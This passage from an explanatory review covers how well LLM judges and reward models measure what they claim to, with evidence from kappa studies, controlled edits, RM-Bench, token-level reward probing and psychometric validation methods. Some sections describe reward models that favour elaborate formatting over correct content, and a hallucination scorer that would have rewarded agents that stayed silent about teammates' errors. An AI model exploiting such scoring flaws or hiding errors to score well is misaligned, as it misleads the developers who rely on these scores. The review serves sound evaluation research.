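Tulu's win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto nearly tripled, from 4.3% to 12.4%, while its other scores barely changed. All three models scored slightly lower on knowledge, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would have seen clear improvements in all three. Part of Magpie's improvement was real, because its safety score rose by five points, but the judge's scores alone could not have shown which of the three models had become safer.

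The experiment used one preference dataset and small models, and Feuer and colleagues caution that other judge benchmarks may behave differently. Their judges also date from 2023 and 2024.

### Cohen's kappa

Later research covers newer judges and often measures agreement with Cohen's kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it corrects for chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

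κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random.

Suppose a person marks 90 of 100 replies as safe and 10 as unsafe, and a judge marks all 100 as safe. They agree 90% of the time, although the judge missed every unsafe reply. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. If both raters had marked half the replies as safe and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

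For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on the benchmarks MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. MT-Bench records experts' preferences between replies. JudgeBench has pairs in which one reply is objectively correct, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
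|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Chance agreement cannot explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one in three, because a verdict can be A, B or a tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48.

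Ties probably account for much of the difference between raw agreement and kappa. Raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If a fifth of the human labels were ties and a judge never gave one, 85% agreement on the other pairs would be 68% agreement overall. If the judge also chose each of the two replies equally often, chance agreement would be 40% and kappa would be 0.47. The judges may therefore be quite good at picking the preferred reply but poor at recognising when neither is better. That weakness matters when a benchmark compares two similar models.

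### Preference and correctness

The same study gives some of the best evidence on whether a judge of preferences can also judge correctness. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical kappas on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences (0.451 to 0.457), but their kappas on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. A developer who validated these judges only against preferences would have seen no reason to choose GPT-5.4, although it was far better at identifying correct answers.

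Llama 3.3 70B changed rank the most, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives a maximum of 14). The 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so a difference of 0.01 could move a judge several places. But on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, and Llama was near the bottom, so its good result on preferences poorly predicted its ability to judge correctness.

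These results also suggest that Feuer and colleagues' findings may not fully apply to newer judges. GPT-4o, one of the judges they used, was weak on JudgeBench, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually chose the correct reply. Current judges may therefore penalise factual errors more heavily than judges from 2024 did. Norman and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with sarcasm and factual errors, so it is unknown how newer judges would weigh the two. They also turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered some scores.

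Qwen 3 8B was a reliable judge with poor validity when Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench test. Its reliability was 0.992, the highest of any judge they tested for consistency, but the share of verdicts it gave to the reply in one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Its verdicts were consistent partly because it repeated this bias.

Changing the judge can change a model's score even if its replies stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared ten judges on four datasets and found that none was best on all four. They also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 at several sizes. Accuracy on LLMBar, a difficult test of whether judges notice which reply followed the instructions, rose from 46% with 1.7 billion parameters to 68% with 32 billion. On the more general comparisons in PandaLM's test set, the larger model scored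 77% and the smaller one 78%.

Collecting several votes from one judge did not help much either. With five votes per item, the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it usually repeated its errors.

### Properties that LLM judges measure well

LLM judges agree well with people on some specific properties. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, which is separate from JudgeBench and collects 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. The researchers gave 11 language models the human annotators' instructions, where these were available. For some datasets, they also estimated a human ceiling from how closely one annotator's labels matched the group's combined labels.

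The table gives some of GPT-4o's results. For graded ratings, the measure is Spearman's rank correlation.

| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | Agreement with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply follows the instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| The same, when the worse reply looks appealing | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Steps in solving school mathematics problems | Correlation | 0.82 | – |
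| Generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Replies in conversations about set topics | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o was about as good as a single annotator at judging the consistency of summaries, and apparently better at judging recipes. It did much worse on conversations about set topics. The models did very poorly on safety, partly because they often refused to give a verdict. Like Ilia and Aziz, Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a judge on the particular task.

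Two other patterns make reuse riskier. On graded ratings, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The models also agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about machine-generated text, which is what language model benchmarks usually contain. These comparisons covered different datasets, so task differences may explain part of both patterns.

More recent judges can match human annotators on some questions of correctness. On answers to technical support questions, the best judge that Yang, Hou and Yang tested had a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the human annotators. On PandaLM's comparisons, the best judge still trailed people, 0.75 to 0.92.

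### Specialised metrics against general judges

Even a good general judge may be worse at scoring a property than a metric trained for it. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that researchers who study reward models and those who study evaluation metrics work on much the same problem but rarely cite each other. To show what each group was missing, Gehrmann tested its tools on the other group's benchmarks.

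He first ran CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on a benchmark for reward models. Each item contained two translations of similar quality, and the scorer had to pick the one people had rated higher. The table compares CometKiwi's accuracy with that of the two best language models on this benchmark.

| Direction of translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
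| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi was best at judging translations into Chinese and about level with the better language model on translations into German. On translations into English, GPT-4o beat CometKiwi by 12 and 18 points. GPT-4o also had the highest average over the four directions, at 72% against 68% for CometKiwi. A small, fairly old metric that is cheap to run can therefore beat large judges on part of its own task, so it belongs in the comparison, though this result does not show that it is better overall.

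Gehrmann then tested LLM judges on SEAHORSE, a dataset of human ratings of summaries in several languages. The judges had to decide whether the source article supported each summary. A metric trained on SEAHORSE ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings. The judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50.

The fine-tuned judges Huang and colleagues tested did much worse than GPT-4, but they were scoring properties they had not been trained to score. Gehrmann, in contrast, tested a metric on the property it was trained to score.

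The metric may also have learned the habits of SEAHORSE's annotators, who agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The LLM judges matched the human labels about as often, between 70% and 74% of the time, so noisy labels may explain much of the judges' low correlation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of summaries, which could mean that both were right where the labels were wrong or that they made the same mistakes. Gehrmann concludes that it is still unclear whether LLM judges have caught up with trained metrics on this task, but that they can be useful when there is no training data.

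### Accurate reports counted as hallucinations

A judge can also follow its prompt exactly and still measure the wrong property. In a June 2026 preprint, Rodrigues studied teams of AI agents that had some wrong information. The preprint reported that hallucinations became more common when every agent's messages went to its teammates, and concluded that errors were spreading through the team. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws that conclusion.

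The original outputs no longer existed, so Rodrigues re-scored outputs from a later, unpublished version of the experiment. In the main task, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a holiday together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and airport. In one condition the agents worked without exchanging messages, and in the other they saw everything their teammates wrote.

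The judge, GPT-4o mini, received each output with six facts about the trip and flagged any fact that a statement in the output contradicted. The hallucination score was the share of facts flagged. For example, the planner might correctly point out a teammate's mistake by writing that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona. The judge would flag the destination because the sentence contained a wrong one, adding one-sixth, or about 0.17, to the output's hallucination score.

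This could happen only when the agents shared messages, because a planner that never saw the booking agent's messages had no wrong destination to report. Sharing messages therefore raised the score even if no agent believed the error, so the difference between the two conditions' scores was unreliable too.

Rodrigues had three newer judges, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, relabel every fact. The judges distinguished outputs that asserted a wrong value from those that only attributed one to another source, and each fact received the majority label. The table gives the average rates for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

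| Measure | No messages (25 trials) | All messages shared (10 trials) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hallucination score | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Any wrong value, new judges | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The last two rows add up to the one above them. Sharing messages made agents mention wrong values much more often but had no clear effect on how often they asserted them (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of 50 outputs the planner and advisor wrote after seeing the messages, the judges labelled none as asserting the wrong city, 49 as attributing it to another source, and one as correct.

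The planner and advisor wrote five of the eight outputs scored in each trial. If all five mentioned both the wrong city and the wrong airport, the average score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208, the maximum possible distortion from these reports. They actually raised it by 0.204.

A more capable judge would not have solved the problem. In the re-scoring, which cost $2.71 in total, most of the original effect remained with the newer judges when Rodrigues counted any mention of a wrong value, as the first judge had. The effect disappeared only when the scoring rule matched the claim about hallucinations.

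No human has checked the new labels yet, although Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for this. The new score rose when agents had wrong instructions, so it can detect asserted errors. But almost all of the rise came from the booking agent stating the errors in its own instructions, so it is only weak evidence that the judges would detect a teammate adopting those errors.

Later results were also less uniform. With Llama agents, two of 40 outputs from the planner and advisor asserted the wrong city. In 40 new trials per condition with Haiku agents, asserted errors fell by 0.051 if two Claude judges had to agree, but rose by 0.016 if either judge's label was enough. Sharing messages may therefore spread a few errors, but even the 0.016 rise is only about a sixteenth of the original effect.

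The scoring mistake could also have led developers to favour agents that kept quiet about errors, because an agent that noticed the wrong city and warned its team got a worse hallucination score than one that ignored the message.

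## Changing the text and looking inside the model: controlled experiments on what a score tracks

Rodrigues could find the scoring mistake because the holiday task had a known city and airport. Most texts have no answer key, and two replies to one prompt usually differ in many ways, any of which could affect the score. Controlled edits help with both problems because a tester changes one thing in a text, scores it again, and needs to know only whether the score should have changed.

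Suppose a judge scores the safety of a reply about storing bleach. Turning the reply into a bulleted list should not affect the score, but changing "keep it away from ammonia" to "keep it next to ammonia" should lower it, because mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas. Which edits should matter depends on the property being scored, and the bulleted list could reasonably change a readability score.

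Earlier experiments on judges mostly used edits that should not have affected the score, such as adding an apology to a reply without otherwise changing its content. A judge could pass all of these tests and still miss a change that should affect the score, such as the one about ammonia.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured the two kinds of response separately:

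S = P[J(x) = J(T(x))], for edits T that leave the construct unchanged

R = P[J(x) ≠ J(T(x))], for edits T that change the construct

Here x is the original text, T(x) is the edited text, and J is the judge's verdict. Invariance, S, is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. R counts every change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction.

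Neither S nor R is enough by itself. A judge that always answers "safe" has an S of 1 and an R of 0, because no edit changes its verdict. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless, and averaging S and R gives 0.5 for each. Chen and colleagues also prove that any combination of S and R is possible, so we can't infer how much a judge misses from evidence that it is consistent.

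S and R also depend on the cutoff between verdicts. If a judge calls a text unsafe only in extreme cases, few edits of any kind will change its verdict, so S rises and R falls. To compare judges fairly, the team asked each one for a graded score, applied their own cutoffs, and compared R where S was at least 0.90.

### Seven judges and overstated scientific claims

The construct in the experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence shows that a method may work better in one river basin. A writer can overstate this by widening the scope, claiming that the method works better in all basins, or by strengthening the claim, saying that it "substantially and consistently" improves performance in that same basin.

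One language model wrote the edits and another checked that each had changed only what it was meant to. Three people then read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and judged whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim and 96 of the 190 meant to leave the claim unchanged, which altered the formatting, made the wording more formal or reordered the clauses.

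Seven judges from other model families, tested in four domains, gave these results.

| Judge | S | R | R, wider claims | R, stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
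| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 32% of the edits that overstated a claim and 5.5% of those that did not. They were clearly responding to the claim itself, but missed about two-thirds of the overstatements. The two judges with the highest invariance, GLM and Llama, had the lowest sensitivity, so a developer who chose a judge for its consistency at these cutoffs would have picked one of the worst at the task.

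All seven judges were more sensitive to edits that widened a claim than to edits that strengthened it, though the difference was negligible for Llama. They detected 45% of the edits that widened a claim by changing a word such as "some" or "often", but only 21% of those that strengthened it by removing a hedge such as "may". The detection rates for the two groups overlapped, however. The judges detected 38% of the edits that strengthened a claim by removing a condition, and 30% of those that widened the population it covered.

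Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature zero. Its verdicts were steadier than its grades, changing after only 8% of the irrelevant edits, so noise cannot account for most of its sensitivity.

These figures concern scientific overclaiming and do not transfer to safety. A dangerous instruction may be much easier to spot than a missing hedge such as "may", or it may be harder to spot if the danger depends on one technical detail. The judges were small or inexpensive models, and frontier models may do considerably better.

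The invariance figure is also incomplete, because it does not cover length. The team planned two kinds of edit that would lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but the annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had stayed the same. Some early padding, such as "as is well known", did add a claim. Even after the team filtered out such phrases, one annotator thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim.

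### Small errors and attractive formatting in reward models

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on small changes in content. Chen and colleagues later wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had measured the sensitivity of judges before, which is too strong if "judges" includes reward models.

One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A correct explanation scored 4.48 on a reward model from the URM family. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct explanation's.

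RM-Bench applies this idea to 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect reply, so a reward model could not score well just by favouring the style of the better language model. The harmful replies to dangerous requests came from a model without safety training. Each reply appears in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

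In three of the nine combinations, the incorrect reply has the more elaborate style. The leading reward models picked the correct reply in only 46.6% of these comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. Over all nine combinations, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an early version of the most downloaded reward model in the earlier table, averaged 70.1%. A reward model with 340 billion parameters averaged 69.5%, so size alone had not solved the problem. These results are from 2024, and newer reward models may do better.

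The design separates two faults that an ordinary benchmark would combine. A reward model that fails even when both replies have the same style is probably missing the error, while one that fails only when the wrong reply looks better can detect the error but gives too much weight to appearance.

### Surface features in the labels

A judge with low sensitivity can still agree well with human labels if the better texts in a dataset also look different. Chen and colleagues tested how well appearance alone predicts human labels. They trained simple classifiers on a dataset's own labels to predict which reply in each pair the label favoured, using only the length of each reply, counts of features such as punctuation and digits, or short sequences of characters. The classifiers were not given the question or the evidence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

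The best classifier was right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. The paper's abstract reports a range of 55% to 67% across five public datasets, but the range comes from four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single replies instead of pairs.

RewardBench shows that trying to correct a bias towards long replies can create the opposite bias. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers required the better reply in each pair to be no longer than the worse one, so that reward models could not succeed by favouring long replies. The designers cannot have applied this rule everywhere, because the better reply is longer in 40.3% of the released pairs. Always choosing the shorter reply is right in the other 59.7%, so a reward model biased towards short replies would have an advantage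 on this benchmark.

This advantage is far too small to explain scores above 90%, but it could affect the order of models that are only a few points apart.

The team proposes measuring how much a dataset can reveal about a judge:

validation power = a_hum − a_surface

Here a_hum is people's agreement with the labels and a_surface is the best surface classifier's agreement with them, both corrected for chance. The classifier's 67.4% on MT-Bench equals a kappa of about 0.35. If people agreed with the labels on 80% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.60, the validation power would be 0.25. A judge's agreement on 67% of pairs would not show that it measures anything beyond length, because a character count can match that agreement.

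High agreement can be most misleading when the labels depend on how the texts were produced. In a dataset built by some of the same researchers, each label records which of two roles a text played when its pair was generated. The surface classifiers got 99.6% of those labels right, so a judge could score almost perfectly on this dataset without assessing any claims.

There are two reasons not to dismiss human agreement altogether. First, surface features may be part of what people want, since longer answers are often more helpful. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether this explains the MT-Bench result. Second, the classifiers had learned from each dataset's own labels, and in the two cases where the team could test one on a different dataset, its kappa was only 0.16 and 0.11. A judge that has never trained on a dataset would have more trouble exploiting its quirks.

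### One-word answers to questions about values

Editing a text tests one difference at a time, but when answers are very short, researchers can score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Many tokens are word fragments or pieces of computer code.

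The results differed even between reward models from the same developer. One based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and "wonder", while one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence. The Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token in its vocabulary.

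A group of people is an odd answer to this question, so a low score is not surprising by itself. A comparison with human rankings gives stronger evidence of a problem. On the website EloEverything, volunteers choose which of two things from Wikipedia they rank higher. "Black people" came about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items in the human ranking, but about 6,591st on average when the reward models scored the same items. Christian and colleagues suspect a side effect of harmlessness training, since names of minority groups may often appear in the replies that annotators reject. Poor documentation of the training data made this hard to check.

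The models' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 with the human ranking. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.29 means agreement on about 64% of pairs. Pairs of reward models had an average tau of 0.55 with each other, or agreement on about 78%. Disagreement with EloEverything is not necessarily an error, because its volunteers are not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question with the help of pictures. The differences between reward models are harder to justify if users treat the models as interchangeable.

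The scores also generally separated positive words more finely than negative ones when the question asked for the greatest or best thing, and on average this pattern reversed when it asked for the worst thing. Many of the models gave higher scores to common words, even after the researchers had accounted for how positive the words were, so those scores partly measure something other than human preference.

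### Leanings inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could have been a coincidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast with 54 versions of the question and 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. The groups were agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "love", which concern relationships.

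When the answer was supposed to be something good, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was supposed to be something bad, the differences reversed. They were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

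The same difference existed before any reward training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could compare ordinary Llama and Gemma models directly. For each token they calculated

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps the result close to zero for tokens that neither model would use. In one comparison of small models, "Freedom" had the highest value of all tokens, meaning that it was the most typical of Llama, and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

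To find out whether training removes the difference, the team trained its own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings. The difference was largest at the start. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, it shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly the same. The source of the data had little effect, but the amount mattered. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the difference. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

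More data may not always be enough. Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, although the group had used a training method designed to preserve features of the base model.

Reward models can therefore reflect values that none of their annotators expressed. This complicates the idea of a trained construct, because two reward models with the same training labels may score values differently. Anyone who uses a preference score to grade ethics or social attitudes should know which base model the scorer was built on. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results also suggest that the base model matters, since the link between RewardBench scores and racial stereotyping disappeared within model families.

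One-word answers cannot show how large these effects are in normal use. Reward models learn from full replies, so scoring a single word is an unusual use of them. A preference for the word "freedom" does not prove that a model would favour a long reply arguing for individual freedom, especially if the other reply is more accurate or better written. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens. They found similar themes, but many of the answers were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write. A more direct test would compare full replies that differ only in the values they express.

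### Reading separate properties from a reward model

Another method looks at the numbers inside the model. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and reply as a long list of numbers, h. The final layer multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

r(x, y) = h · w

A researcher can leave the reward model unchanged and train a new final layer, called a linear probe, on the same h to predict something else, such as whether the reply is harmful. If the probe predicts harm accurately on new texts, h contains information about harm.

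*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build a benchmark called MRMBench, which has separate probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe is trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled replies and tested on about 1,000 others. One version has two labels per property, such as harmful and harmless, and a harder version has three.

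For harmlessness, the probe on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B was right 90.9% of the time with two labels and 87.3% with three. The probe on Eurus-RM-7B, one of the models Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied, was right 82.2% and 79.8% of the time. No model had the most accurate probe for every property.

Some of the other results are probably weak evidence about the reward models. The probes on five models all scored exactly 90.9% for complexity with two labels, most likely because about 91% of the test replies had the same label and these probes always predicted it. The harmlessness results suggest a similar problem for RM-Gemma-2B, a small model whose probe scored 54.5% with two labels and 45.5% with three. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the probe had labeled every reply harmful in one version and harmless in the other. Publishing the score for always guessing the most common label would have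 made such cases obvious.

High probe accuracy does not show that the score uses the information the probe reads. Suppose h has only two numbers, one for how useful a reply is and one for how harmful it is. If the weights in w are 1 and 0, the score depends only on usefulness. A probe could still identify harmful replies perfectly by reading the second number, so a developer would be wrong to take its accuracy as evidence that the reward model measures safety.

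Low probe accuracy is ambiguous too. UltraRM-13B's probe also scored only 54.5% for harmlessness, yet in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test the model scored the less safe reply higher 68% of the time. Reversing its score would usually pick the safer reply, so the score contains some information about safety, at least when comparing two replies to one prompt. The probe may have failed because the task was different or its training was too short.

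Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that their probes predict practical results. They trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, used each to train a language model, and compared the trained model's replies with those of the starting model. For every property, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained model won. But more preference data may improve a reward model in many ways at once, so the correlations do not show that better harmlessness representations in particular made the language model less harmful.

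They also used h to recognise unfamiliar replies. During training, they ignored the reward for any reply whose h was far from the typical values for all six properties. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to the starting model's 62.5% of the time, compared with about 57% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they ignored the same number of rewards at random. Distance from typical values is a useful warning sign for unusual text, but it does not show which property determined a score.

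### ArmoRM's 19 labelled outputs

ArmoRM appears to avoid the problem of guessing what a score contains, because it produces 19 separate scores with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took an existing reward model, left it unchanged, and trained a final layer to predict 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets. The total score is

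R = Σₖ gₖ(x) × (rₖ − λₖ r_verbosity)

Each rₖ is one of the 19 scores. The weights gₖ(x) are never negative, add up to 1, and depend on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. The term with λₖ reduces the influence of length, which was necessary because most of the scores were strongly correlated with verbosity. That correlation is a sign of poor discriminant validity.

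ArmoRM does well on RewardBench, but that result validates its total score, not the 19 scores that make it up. An informal online analysis tested those scores separately. In its first test, a score succeeded if it was higher for the preferred reply in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically significant. Only one score succeeded on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2 pairs that differed in overall quality.

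The labels could be correct despite the poor result on HH-RLHF. A verbosity score should measure length, so there is no reason to expect it to predict which reply people prefer. The helpfulness score favoured the preferred reply in only 43% of pairs, but in many of the HH-RLHF pairs people chose the less harmful reply, which is often the less helpful one.

A fairer test used HelpSteer2, where people had rated each reply for five properties on a scale from 0 to 4. The test was limited to pairs of replies that differed by at least two points on one property and by no more than one point on the others. For each pair, it checked the ArmoRM score with the same name as that property.

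| ArmoRM score | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on pairs that differ mainly in this property |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39% | 95% |
| Complexity | 38% | 86% |
| Coherence | 47% | 67% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 65% |

The verbosity and complexity scores match their labels very well, although the complexity test had only 35 pairs. The other three scores do better than chance but make many mistakes.

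The helpfulness score also seems to measure something broader than helpfulness. On the 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, at least four of the other scores picked the more helpful reply 71% or 72% of the time, about four points more often than the helpfulness score did. With so few pairs, that lead could be chance, but a score that measured helpfulness specifically should have done clearly better than the others. Across replies from HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94, so they measured nearly the same thing.

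The same analysis trained linear probes to predict whether each of the 19 scores was above or below its median, and the probes were right 74% to 92% of the time. This accuracy is weak evidence that the scores match their names. ArmoRM calculates each score as a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so a linear probe on those numbers was almost certain to recover it, and would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the 19 names.

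## Testing a scorer before giving it a new use: methods from psychological and educational testing

The names of several of ArmoRM's 19 scores poorly described what they measured. An exam's title can also mislead, and psychologists and educational testers have developed ways to check what a score means before anyone acts on it. Under the testing standards, a developer who wants to use a preference model to block a chatbot's unsafe replies must justify this new interpretation of the model's score, and several established methods can provide the evidence.

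### Kane's method: writing out the argument

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, treats validation as an argument. The user writes down every claim that leads from the score to the decision, then collects evidence for and against each one. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, names four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. The table applies these steps to the claim "this preference model can filter unsafe replies".

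| Step | What the developer assumes | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The number depends on what the reply says, whatever its formatting | Controlled edits, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues |
| Generalisation | A reworded request would produce much the same number | Scores for several wordings of each request |
| Extrapolation | Replies with low scores are the unsafe ones | Correlations with human ratings of safety and of other properties |
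| Implications | One cutoff works for every request and blocks few safe replies | Error rates at that cutoff on real conversations |

A good RewardBench result supports only part of this chain. The benchmark's safety section gives some support to the extrapolation step, but the benchmark does not test a cutoff, so the last step could still fail.

Kane's method shows where evidence is missing, though it produces none itself. If a developer knows that the score is repeatable but nobody has compared it with safety ratings, measuring repeatability again adds little. Deciding in advance which result would refute each claim also helps, because a developer who already wants the filter can easily write a persuasive argument for it.

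### Campbell and Fiske's matrix: safety or helpfulness?

For the extrapolation step, the developer needs to know whether the score tracks safety more closely than anything else. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a method for such questions, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The tester measures at least two properties with at least two methods and correlates all the results.

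*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) used the matrix to check ergonomic assessments of factory work and lists the main criteria. Each measure's reliability should be the highest figure in its part of the matrix. Two measures of the same property should correlate well, and more strongly than measures of different properties, even when those different properties are measured by the same method. A shared method can itself create correlations. For example, a person who likes a reply may rate it generously on everything.

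The figures in the following matrix are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Preference model | Human safety ratings | Human helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | (0.90) | | |
| Human safety ratings | 0.35 | (0.70) | |
| Human helpfulness ratings | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

A developer who collected only safety ratings would see a correlation of 0.35 and might call it modest support for the filter. The helpfulness ratings change the picture, since the score follows them much more closely. But the safety ratings are also noisier, and noise lowers a correlation, so the comparison may be unfair. Charles Spearman's correction from 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

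corrected r = r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. The corrected correlation is 0.35/√(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.44 for safety and 0.60/√(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.71 for helpfulness. The score still correlates more strongly with helpfulness than with safety, so the developer should not read it as a measure of safety.

Even the correlation of 0.44 may reflect little sensitivity to safety. The same correction raises the correlation between human safety and helpfulness ratings from 0.40 to 0.53. A model that responded only to helpfulness would still correlate with safety at about 0.71 × 0.53, or 0.38, which is only 0.06 below 0.44.

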